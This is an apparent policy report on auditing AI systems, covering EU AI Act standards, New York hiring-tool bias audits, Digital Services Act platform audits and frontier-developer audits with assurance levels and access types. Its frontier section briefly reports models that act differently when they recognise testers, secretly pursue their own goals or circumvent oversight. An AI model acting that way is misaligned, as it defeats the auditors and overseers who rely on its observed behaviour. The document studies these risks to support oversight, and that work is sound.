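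Once a standard is on that list, a company that follows it gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The company may comply in another way, but then it has to show that its system meets those requirements. Under some product laws, a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards may also assess its own product instead of using an outside body. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms that this option remains open when the product contains high-risk AI. Harmonised standards can therefore reduce the number of third-party assessments as well as improve them.

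The standards are years late. According to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The committee missed that deadline and then a new one of August 2025. Adam Leon Smith's newsletter attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, the standards bodies' limited resources and the need for agreement in an unusually large and diverse committee. The committee also could not simply adopt existing international standards, because they do not cover some of the Act's requirements.

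In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of experts who would finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be ready by the last quarter of 2026. That date seems to have been optimistic. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reported that several standards were expected only by April 2027, and that the Commission was drafting guidelines in case they were late.

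So far there is one harmonised standard, EN 18286. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it covers how providers in every sector set up and maintain a quality management system. It is therefore another process standard. *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), from BSI, the British standards body that sells the text, says companies already using ISO/IEC 42001 can use a mapping between their existing system and the Act's obligations. ISO/IEC 42001 itself gives no presumption of conformity, because it is not on the Official Journal's list. The remaining standards were still under development in October.

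The delay led the EU to change the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk rules should start only after standards or similar specifications were available, with a final date in case they never came. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, gives that date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring. The final law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has fixed dates. It names the late standards as one reason why compliance had become harder than expected, along with delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the length of each postponement:

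| High-risk systems | Old date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The new dates may still be tight. EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to publication in the Official Journal. If other standards are finished in April 2027 and take as long, companies will have about five months to apply them before the Annex III rules start. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has only postponed the real problem, which is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems.

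Standards for frontier models are further behind. By October 2026 the Commission had not even requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. It recommends the code of practice instead, but following the code does not give a developer the presumption of conformity.

### Early standards or good ones

In its roadmap, the UK government considered certifying the methods that auditors use and decided that the market was not ready. Good practice is still emerging, so a certificate could suggest a consensus that does not exist, and auditors would find it harder to change a method once it was certified. Certification is also slow, and a frontier developer might replace its model before the process finished. In a survey cited in the roadmap, cybersecurity products took six months to a year on average to get through one well-known scheme.

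A bad standard can also do more damage than none. If it specifies a particular test, companies will train their systems to pass it, and those that find a better test will have little reason to use it. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. For example, a company sued over a harmful product would want to use its certificate as a defense in court.

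But audits without common standards are hard to compare. One auditor might run 100 scenarios and another 10,000, and both could report finding no serious problems. Companies could then pick the auditor with the easier test. The same UK roadmap concedes that standards are still developing, so it is unclear what AI systems and their assessors should be held to. Legislators will not always wait for those standards. Bramwell (2026) complains in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that Illinois has required an audit from a profession that does not exist.

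The case for waiting is strongest for numerical limits and named tests, which are the parts most likely to be wrong, and much weaker for rules about reporting. A standard could already require auditors to state which version they tested, how many scenarios they ran, who chose them and what they were not allowed to see. Those details will matter whichever tests turn out to be best, and publishing them would help researchers find out which are. Standards could go further and set out how to measure bias, even while legislators are still arguing about how much to allow. BSI's own auditing service, for example, uses an ISO/IEC document on bias to keep its measurements consistent.

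### Private bodies and public values

How much bias to allow is a question of value, and some critics object that private committees dominated by industry are answering such questions without a public mandate. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports a count of JTC 21's members by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying. Of the 143 members, 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from universities and 9% from civil society. Taking part requires time and money, which a large company can spare more easily than a charity.

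In July 2025 the group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, as the EU's Court of Justice had held in 2016, and that the public should therefore know who writes them. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients.

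The European Commission replied that EU legislation sets the essential requirements and leaves the technical details to the standards, and that it monitors how the standards bodies write them. Seven of its officials follow the committee's work as non-voting observers, and its experts check every standard before listing it. The European Parliament and national governments can still object after a standard is listed. The committee also has members from outside industry. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* says that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* shows that the European Trade Union Confederation attended a committee meeting in Copenhagen.

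These safeguards are real, but the Commission's defence depends on separating legal requirements cleanly from technical detail. It told the Ombudsman that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements. If the Act requires only "appropriate" accuracy, a committee that turns this into a number is making a political choice that looks technical. The Commission could refuse to list the standard, but that would cause further delay. It had also told the complainant that it held no documents showing which organisations the experts belonged to, so it was poorly placed to judge whether the committee was balanced.

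The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the record published with the European Commission's reply (2026). In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published two days later, Anjinho still asked for more openness about how the standards are developed. The Commission also plans to reform standard-setting. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the reforms would speed up the work and give smaller companies more say. This would spread influence more evenly within industry but would not by itself give the public more influence.

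A committee can avoid the accusation by writing a process standard, which tells companies to set a limit but lets them choose the number. The organisation that runs the benefit system then decides how many sick people the system may wrongly refuse. Legislators who want that decision to have a public mandate would have to write the limit into law themselves, or name a public body to set and update it.

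## Auditing hiring tools and online platforms

New York City and the European Union both require audits without setting a limit on how much harm is acceptable. New York's Local Law 144 prescribes an exact calculation for hiring tools but no passing score. The EU's Digital Services Act requires auditors to judge whether the largest online platforms comply with a long list of duties, and it lets the platforms decide how to measure their compliance. Auditors have published reports under both laws.

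### New York's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a ban on using an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The ban applies even if the software only screens CVs at an early stage. But the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the ban to employers who rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or let it overrule other conclusions, so an employer who gives a software score and an interview equal weight needs no audit.

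The employer must make sure the tool is audited, but the supplier may commission the audit and share the result with customers. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or supplier. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city keeps no list of approved auditors, so anyone who meets these conditions can do the audit.

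The auditor normally uses historical records of how the tool treated real applicants. These may come from several employers, even ones hiring for different jobs, but an employer that already uses the tool can rely on a pooled audit only if it gave the auditor its own records. If there are too few records for a statistically significant result, the auditor may use test data instead, such as invented CVs. The department has not set requirements for test data or a threshold for significance, but the published summary must explain where the data came from.

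For each group of applicants, the auditor then calculates two figures:

selection rate = applicants selected ÷ all applicants in the group

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 45 of 100 men, the impact ratio for women is 0.67 (30% ÷ 45%), meaning women are selected at two-thirds the rate of men. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women. In the city's worked example, men have a slightly higher selection rate than women, but Black men have the second-lowest rate of the 14 combined groups.

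Some tools give applicants a score without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a *scoring rate*, the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants.

An impact ratio of 0.67 would fall short of the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US federal guidelines from 1978. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection procedure puts a group at a disadvantage. A low ratio does not prove illegal discrimination, because the employer can still show that the procedure is job-related and necessary for the business. New York adopted the guidelines' method of calculation but not the 0.8 threshold. Local Law 144 does not require an employer to act, however low the ratio, but one that keeps using a biased tool may be breaking other discrimination laws.

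The four-fifths rule may soon lose its official status. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal regulator, wants to withdraw the guidelines that contain it, and the proposal went to the White House for review in October 2026, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Workers could still sue because a statute gives them that right, according to the US law firm Ogletree. New York City's formulas are in its own rule, so auditors could keep using them. But the city takes its race and sex categories from an annual federal report. The EEOC voted 2–1 on 8 December to end that report, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), so the city may have to write its own list.

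Employers must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, and each group's size, rate and impact ratio. They must keep this summary online until six months after they last use the tool. Few employers seem to have published audits at first. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of nineteen published audits in the first six months.

### What the impact ratio misses

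The ratio covers only applicants whose sex and race the auditor knows. Some applicants leave those questions blank, and the city does not let auditors infer the answers with software. If 20 more women had applied in the example above without stating their sex, and the tool had selected 15 of them, the true selection rate for women would be 45 out of 120, or 37.5%, and the true impact ratio would be 0.83. Missing answers could just as easily make the calculated ratio too high. The employer must publish the number of people left out, which is 250 in the city's worked example, so readers can at least see how much data is missing.

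The impact ratio is unstable for small groups. In the same example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The 0.79 is the only ratio below 0.8 in the example, and the auditor could leave it out because the group makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor would have to justify the omission and still report the group's size and selection rate.

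Chance also affects the results for groups that are too big to leave out. If a tool treated men and women alike, a gap as large as 30 out of 100 selected from one sex and 45 out of 100 from the other would occur only about 3% of the time. A gap of 6 out of 20 versus 9 out of 20 would occur often, although the impact ratio is the same. An employer with few applicants could therefore publish a ratio that makes a fair tool look biased or a biased tool look fair.

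Pooling records from several employers gives auditors a larger sample, but opposite biases at different employers can cancel out in the pooled figures. If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men at one company, and 50 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men at another, the pooled selection rate is 40% for both sexes. The impact ratio is then 1.00, and the rule does not require a separate figure for each company.

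Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that the scoring rate cannot reliably detect bias because it does not capture differences across the whole range of scores. For example, half of the men and half of the women might score above the median while men take all of the top ten places. The impact ratio would be 1.00, but an employer who considered only the top ten would interview no women. Filippi and colleagues find the same fault with the city's earlier proposal to compare average scores.

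The required calculations also leave out age and disability. Software that scores recorded interviews may mark down applicants who stammer, and a tool that favours recent graduates will tend to reject older people, yet both could have perfect ratios for sex and race. The city's calculations are only a minimum, so an auditor could add other groups. But US law restricts what employers may ask about disability before they offer someone a job, so the auditor would often lack the data.

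A New York auditor also does not have to find out whether the tool picks good employees. A tool that chose applicants at random would be useless, but its impact ratio would be close to 1.00 in a large sample. A typing test for typists might predict their performance well and still have a ratio of 0.7. One response in New York City's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that the draft rule equated bias with differences between groups. Federal law, unlike the New York audit, deals with both issues, since an employer whose procedure disadvantages a group has to prove that the procedure is job-related.

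*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) finds that the rules do not even specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. If recruiters often overrule the tool, the two approaches could give very different results.

### Europe's platform audits

The Digital Services Act gives auditors a much wider job. Its strictest rules apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining VLOP*). *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists TikTok, LinkedIn and the Chinese marketplace AliExpress among them. The European Commission added Reddit, the gaming platform Roblox and ChatGPT in August 2026, so a general-purpose chatbot will now face these audits too.

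These companies must assess and reduce *systemic risks*, such as the spread of illegal content, harm to children and threats to free expression. They also have more specific duties, such as offering users a feed that does not depend on profiling. Under Article 37 of the Act, an outside auditor checks at least once a year whether the platform has complied with all these duties and with any codes of conduct it has signed. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that the auditor must reach a "reasonable" level of assurance, the higher of the two levels that accountants use.

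The platform hires the auditor, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the procedure for these audits. It pays for the audit in addition to the supervisory fee it owes the Commission. Although the platform chooses its auditor, the Digital Services Act requires it to give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and to answer questions.

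The auditor cannot test everything on a service with 45 million users, so the audit begins with a risk analysis. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) lists three risks that auditors were to consider under the draft procedure. *Inherent risk* is the chance that the platform breaches a duty, given how the service works. *Control risk* is the chance that the platform's own checks miss the breach, and *detection risk* is the chance that the auditor misses it too.

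Accountancy textbooks multiply inherent risk, control risk and detection risk to get the overall chance of overlooking a breach. If an auditor puts inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%, and accepts a 5% overall chance, detection risk can be at most 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5) = 12.5%. If the platform had no working checks, control risk would be 100% and the limit would fall to 6.25%, so the auditor would have to test more. For most platform duties these percentages are little better than guesses, but the method still directs the auditor's time to where a breach is most likely to go unnoticed.

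The audit ends in one of three opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A negative conclusion on a single duty makes the overall opinion negative, so readers need the conclusions on each duty to tell a platform that fails one from a platform that fails twenty. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) quotes the Act's requirement that the auditor recommend specific measures and a timeframe unless the opinion is positive. The platform then has a month to adopt an audit implementation report. It can reject a recommendation, but it has to explain why and describe what it will do instead.

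### The platforms' own benchmarks

According to Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater*, platforms write internal benchmarks for each duty, and auditors use these to decide whether a platform has reduced a risk sufficiently. An auditor who finds a benchmark too lenient may not replace it, but can remark on it in a "positive with comments" opinion. Deloitte, itself a large audit firm, notes that many audit firms and platforms had recommended changes of this kind when the Commission consulted on the draft.

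A platform might, for example, set itself the benchmark of closing 90% of young children's accounts within a week of a complaint. An auditor can check that figure quite reliably. But if nobody complains about most of these accounts, the platform can meet its benchmark while thousands of young children keep using the service.

Separate benchmarks also make platforms hard to compare, although the European Commission wanted the published reports to make comparison possible. Two platforms can both receive a positive opinion even if one set itself a much easier benchmark. In July 2025, the Commission issued guidelines that provide a common reference point on child safety. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that most companies now compare their procedures with those guidelines, which they had not done a year earlier.

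### What the published rounds found

Large accountancy firms did much of the first round of audits, which companies published in late 2024. EY audited Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. The reference list of *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) shows that EY also audited Google Search, among other services. Consultancies compete for this work too. FTI Consulting, for example, audits Pornhub.

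FTI has rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for two years in a row. Scott and Jahangir recount that the company again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected this reasoning. Some of the disagreement is factual, since researchers could measure where visitors go after a site introduces age checks. But FTI also had to weigh the safety of children against the privacy of adults, and a private consultancy has no public mandate to do that. The repeated rating is evidence that an auditor can contradict a paying client on an important question, and that the client can keep its policy anyway.

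Auditors depend heavily on how platforms describe their own risks. In 2025 most platforms called generative AI an emerging threat, but in 2026 most treat it as part of many different harms. X was under investigation over sexual images that its chatbot, Grok, had allegedly made of people without their consent. Scott and Jahangir found that X acknowledged in its risk assessment that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but mostly discussed them as images that people make elsewhere and bring to the platform.

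TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. It was unclear how many AI-generated videos there were in total, so an auditor could confirm TikTok's count and still not know what share the company had missed.

Scott and Jahangir caution that these documents do not address whether the companies are keeping users safe. They compare the companies' performance with the risks named in the Act. Some companies had not published their 2026 documents by the start of December, so the findings from the latest round are incomplete.

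Researchers have proposed ways for auditors to collect more direct evidence. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines how EY and KPMG handled the duties on recommender systems, the software that decides what each user sees, and argues for auditing the algorithms' behaviour. To check a feed that is meant to work without profiling, an auditor could read the platform's policy and the relevant code. The auditor could also open two accounts, switch profiling off on both, watch only football on one and only cooking on the other, and see whether the feeds diverge. This test can reveal faults that the platform's engineers do not know about.

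For illegal content, *Doing Audits Right?* considers combining samples of posts with legal analysis. If an auditor draws 1,000 posts at random and lawyers judge 5 of them illegal, the best estimate for the whole platform is 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 1.2%. A record of complaints would cover only the posts that users noticed and reported. Lawyers may disagree about individual posts, and rare harms need a different approach because a random sample is likely to miss them. If one post in 100,000 contains a credible death threat, a sample of 1,000 has only a 1% chance of including one.

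### A fixed calculation or a broad judgement

Two New York auditors with the same data should arrive at the same impact ratio, and readers can recalculate it from the published numbers. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their audit firm, Eticas, built to streamline the procedure. But two auditors of an online platform could read the same files and disagree about whether it protects children adequately. The platform could then look for the more lenient auditor. An employer would gain nothing by doing this, because its auditor only performs a prescribed calculation.

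New York's calculation counts only people who apply for a job. The city exempts software that scans a bank of CVs or invites people to apply. Suppose an online platform shows a job advert to 900 men and 100 women, a tenth of each group applies, and the employer's tool selects half of the applicants from each group. The impact ratio is 1.00 because the selection rates are equal, although 45 of the 50 people selected are men. A platform auditor in Europe could investigate how the platform distributes job adverts, because discrimination is one of the risks to fundamental rights that platforms have to assess. But if the platform's own assessment did not mention job adverts, the auditor might never investigate them, and the public would have no figure to question.

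An audit can combine fixed measurements with the auditor's judgment. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds criteria for governance and risk assessment to the New York audit's calculation. The auditor can ask who in the company is responsible for addressing bias and whether anyone has considered older or disabled applicants. Legislators could add a few fixed measurements to platform audits, such as the share of illegal posts in a random sample, but auditors would still have to judge whether that share was acceptable.

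## Auditing the developers of frontier models

Hiring tools and online platforms are already in use when auditors examine them. But a frontier developer's most capable model may be one that no customer has seen, either because the company's staff use it for months before release or because it never goes on sale. An auditor who looks only at products would miss such a model.

### Why the audit covers the whole company

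Suppose a developer sells a chatbot and keeps a newer model for its own engineers. An auditor tests the chatbot thoroughly and finds that it refuses to help with cyberattacks. The newer model has no such safeguards, can run programs on the company's servers, and is stored on a poorly protected network. The finding about the chatbot is correct, but it says very little about how dangerous the company is. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an *abstraction error* and describe four ways it can happen:

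- The auditor examines the best-known model, while the developer also runs research versions, previews for partners, and versions with different safeguards for particular customers.
- The developer changes something around the model after the test. If it loosens a filter or connects the model to a new tool, the same model may become easier to misuse.
- Components that are safe separately are unsafe together. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help when other software gives it the task as a long series of small steps.
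- The public service is secure but the company's internal systems are not. Anyone who steals a model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, can run it without the developer's safeguards. Thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

The mistake can also make a company look worse than it is, since strong controls may keep a model with worrying tendencies fairly safe.

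Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. Hardware records can reveal activity that the company didn't disclose. If a company's chips ran for a total of 10 million hours in a quarter, and its declared training runs, experiments and customer traffic account for 8 million, the auditor can ask what the other 2 million were for. Governance covers who decides on a release, how the company responds to incidents, and whether staff feel able to raise problems. Examining governance also helps the auditor judge how far to trust the company's documents.

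A narrower audit would be cheaper and its conclusion easier to check. Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit may cover only one part of a company, as long as the report explains how that part relates to the rest. The audits they propose would not cover the wider effects of AI on society, such as economic upheaval or people losing skills they no longer practise.

### Four levels of assurance

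The paper defines a frontier audit by its deep access to non-public information, but that could describe either three weeks of testing or a permanent presence inside the company. It therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Several co-authors work for organisations that already assess frontier models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and those organisations could gain work if the proposal were widely adopted.

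| Level | Time | What the auditor can examine | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | One system, in several versions and with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Several months or more | Parts of the models' inner workings; test logs, computing records and decision records; staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
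| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models in full; any process or decision, as it happens | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident hardware records and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as very uncertain, and the dates for the top two levels assumed large investments soon after January 2026.

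At **AAL-1**, the auditor largely takes the company's word for anything outside the tests. The auditor might conclude, for example, that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Such an audit can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork, but not a second model that the company never disclosed. Some professions would not call this an audit. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples.

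An **AAL-2** auditor relies mainly on first-hand evidence. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, confirms that the model being audited is the one customers use, and asks staff whether decisions follow the written policy. These checks can expose carelessness and selective reporting. If a developer ran a test ten times and published only the best result, the auditor could find the other nine in the logs. But the auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone.

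At **AAL-3**, the auditor can examine anything in the company and follows major training runs and releases as they happen. Most attempts to hide something should fail. Several accredited auditors share the work, an oversight body can inspect the audit itself, and someone other than the audited company must pay for it. A company could still defeat the audit by corrupting the monitoring system or colluding with others.

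**AAL-4** is for people who assume the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues borrow its methods from the verification of arms control treaties. Several teams work independently, inspectors arrive unannounced and take apart sample chips to look for tampering, and whistleblowers earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power. AAL-4 could be used for an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China, since neither government would trust what the other country's companies say.

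Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest that "most advanced" could mean, for example, a company that, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They leave open which developers would need the top two levels.

The level describes how confident the auditor is in its findings, not how well the company did, so an AAL-3 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a developer's safeguards are terrible.

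### What each kind of access reveals

The levels differ mostly in what the auditor can see. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from a taskforce at the British defence think tank RUSI, divides access to models into three common categories: black-box, grey-box and white-box.

With *black-box* access, the auditor sends the model requests and reads its answers. This is enough to find many dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. But if the model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the auditor cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safeguards blocked the answer. The difference matters if criminals later find a way round the safeguards. Testing a version without safeguards would help the auditor find out. The auditor can also try only a limited number of requests, and may misjudge why the model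 answered as it did.

*Grey-box* access adds information about some of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. These probabilities can show that the model was almost certain to refuse one request and close to answering another, even when the two refusals look identical. The auditor may also be able to train the model a little further. If a model that failed a test passes easily after training on a handful of examples, it probably already had the ability.

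*White-box* access includes the weights, the model's internal calculations as it answers, and the training data. An auditor can search the data for test questions the model may have memorised, or look inside the model for signs that it recognises when it is being tested. However, researchers can interpret only part of what they find inside the model. Full access to one model reveals nothing about other models or why the company decided to release this one.

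Auditors of frontier developers need access to documents and staff. Meeting minutes might show that the safety team asked for two more weeks of testing and did not get them. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks that an auditor with a million documents is as helpless as one with none, and that auditors primarily need access to people. An engineer can point to the ten documents that matter, but may also be mistaken or protective of their employer, so auditors have to check what engineers say against the records.

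In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stationing outside evaluators inside frontier companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Chiodo objects that evaluators who befriend staff at Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Companies could rotate the evaluators to keep them from getting too close to staff, but each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.

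Auditors may also need to hide their identity. In August, the research lab Transluce reported that frontier models change their behaviour depending on who the user appears to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but newer models' written reasoning no longer reveals that they have recognised someone. An auditor could send some requests through accounts that look like ordinary customers', or examine a random sample of real conversations. Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that such samples do not help to anticipate new problems.

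The terms for types of access are still unsettled. Brundage and colleagues include the model's written reasoning and its word probabilities in the black-box access of an AAL-1 audit, whereas Hurel and colleagues class the probabilities and the unedited reasoning as grey-box. A contract that promises "black-box access" could therefore leave unclear whether the auditor will see them.

### Letting auditors in without letting the model out

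Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access to their models. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the whole model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues set out to show which kinds of access carry which risks, so that developers would not have to choose between refusing access and granting it without knowing the risks. They consulted 39 experts, some from frontier developers, and held three workshops. Google supported the project, and its models are among those that outsiders want to examine.

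The taskforce rated each combination of access and threat as low, medium or high. It judged permission to change a model's weights the most dangerous form of access, because an intruder using the auditor's account could remove safeguards or plant a hidden flaw that affects every later user. It judged sending requests and reading answers among the safest, though a competitor could collect enough answers to train an imitation. The taskforce calls its ratings indicative and concedes that some threats are hypothetical. Many of its examples of theft and leaks did not involve evaluators, so they are weak evidence that auditors would be a major source of leaks.

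Its proposed protections mostly come from ordinary cybersecurity. The developer gives auditors only the access their task requires, and they work in a sealed computing environment where they can test the weights but cannot copy them. The developer logs their sessions, and their passwords expire automatically. Contracts require them to destroy data afterwards and report any breach. For the industry, Hurel and colleagues recommend a shared vocabulary for levels of access, common security practices, and a way to pool information about incidents so that the risk ratings can improve.

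The taskforce deliberately does not define how much access is sufficient, so a developer could adopt all of the taskforce's protections and still give auditors very little access.

Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train its next model on them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that the developer cannot observe. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that keeps each side's secrets from the other, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

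### What outside evaluators do now

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer, according to Brundage and colleagues. A few government institutes and private groups saw more, such as a model's unpublished reasoning or internal documents. Evaluators usually tested a model once, under a confidential contract, and developers did not always name the evaluators they used. Developers often updated their systems without inviting anyone to repeat the tests.

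Evaluators tend to specialise. According to Hurel and colleagues, METR measures models' ability to carry out substantial tasks on their own, Apollo Research looks for models that secretly pursue their own goals, and Irregular tests models' hacking skills. The UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. These groups may ask whether a model can do something dangerous, whether it tends to, whether its safeguards hold under attack, and how much it would help someone who wanted to cause harm. Most of this work is still evaluation rather than audit, because evaluators seldom check the company's security or management against any criteria.

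The White House accord could change this. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, that focuses on independent audits and "robust internal controls". Stan reports that the companies have also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. If they keep to this timetable, they will hire their auditors in December, before settling the standards for the controls those auditors are supposed to check.

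There may also be too few qualified auditors. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody else can check that role's work. An evaluator with three specialists in biological weapons could run an excellent test but be unable to audit a developer's data centres.

### The Illinois Act

Illinois became the first US state to require third-party audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). California and New York have similar disclosure laws, but the law firm Cooley notes that neither requires an audit.

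The Illinois General Assembly defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. If 25,000 AI chips each performed 400 trillion operations a second, they would reach that total in just under four months. Any company that trains such a model is a frontier developer and has to publish some basic facts about it. Only a *large* frontier developer, one that together with its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, needs an audit.

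A start-up that had raised $2 billion from investors but sold little would therefore need no audit, even if its model was as capable as those of the large developers. Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger, because a company with better training methods might build an equally capable model with half the operations and fall outside the Act. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define frontier models by their capabilities, which are more closely related to risk but harder to measure.

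The Act requires a developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. It sets no deadline for completing the audit.

The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which contains the rules on frontier AI frameworks and on what developers must publish. This section covers much more than released products, since frameworks must address the security of unreleased weights, internal governance, and the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. The required audit does not cover the duties to report serious incidents to the state and to protect whistleblowers, because those are in other sections.

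The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accountancy firm could presumably qualify by bringing in specialists. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which are well established for company accounts but barely exist for frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result.

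The Illinois Act requires developers to give auditors all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted copies of everything they publish under it. The Act does not mention interviews with staff or tests of the model. An auditor could argue that the model counts as material, but a developer could reply that only documents are reasonably necessary to check compliance.

To protect its secrets, a developer may require auditors to read documents on its premises and may stop them from taking notes, making copies or removing anything. These limits make leaks less likely, but an auditor without notes will find it hard to show later what a conclusion was based on. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep enough records for someone else to repeat the work. A developer could allow this and still protect its secrets by letting auditors keep their notes in a locked room at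 the company.

**The report.** It must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the section;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior people to be responsible and given them enough power;
- the names of everyone who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they have, and how the auditor manages such conflicts;
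- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature.

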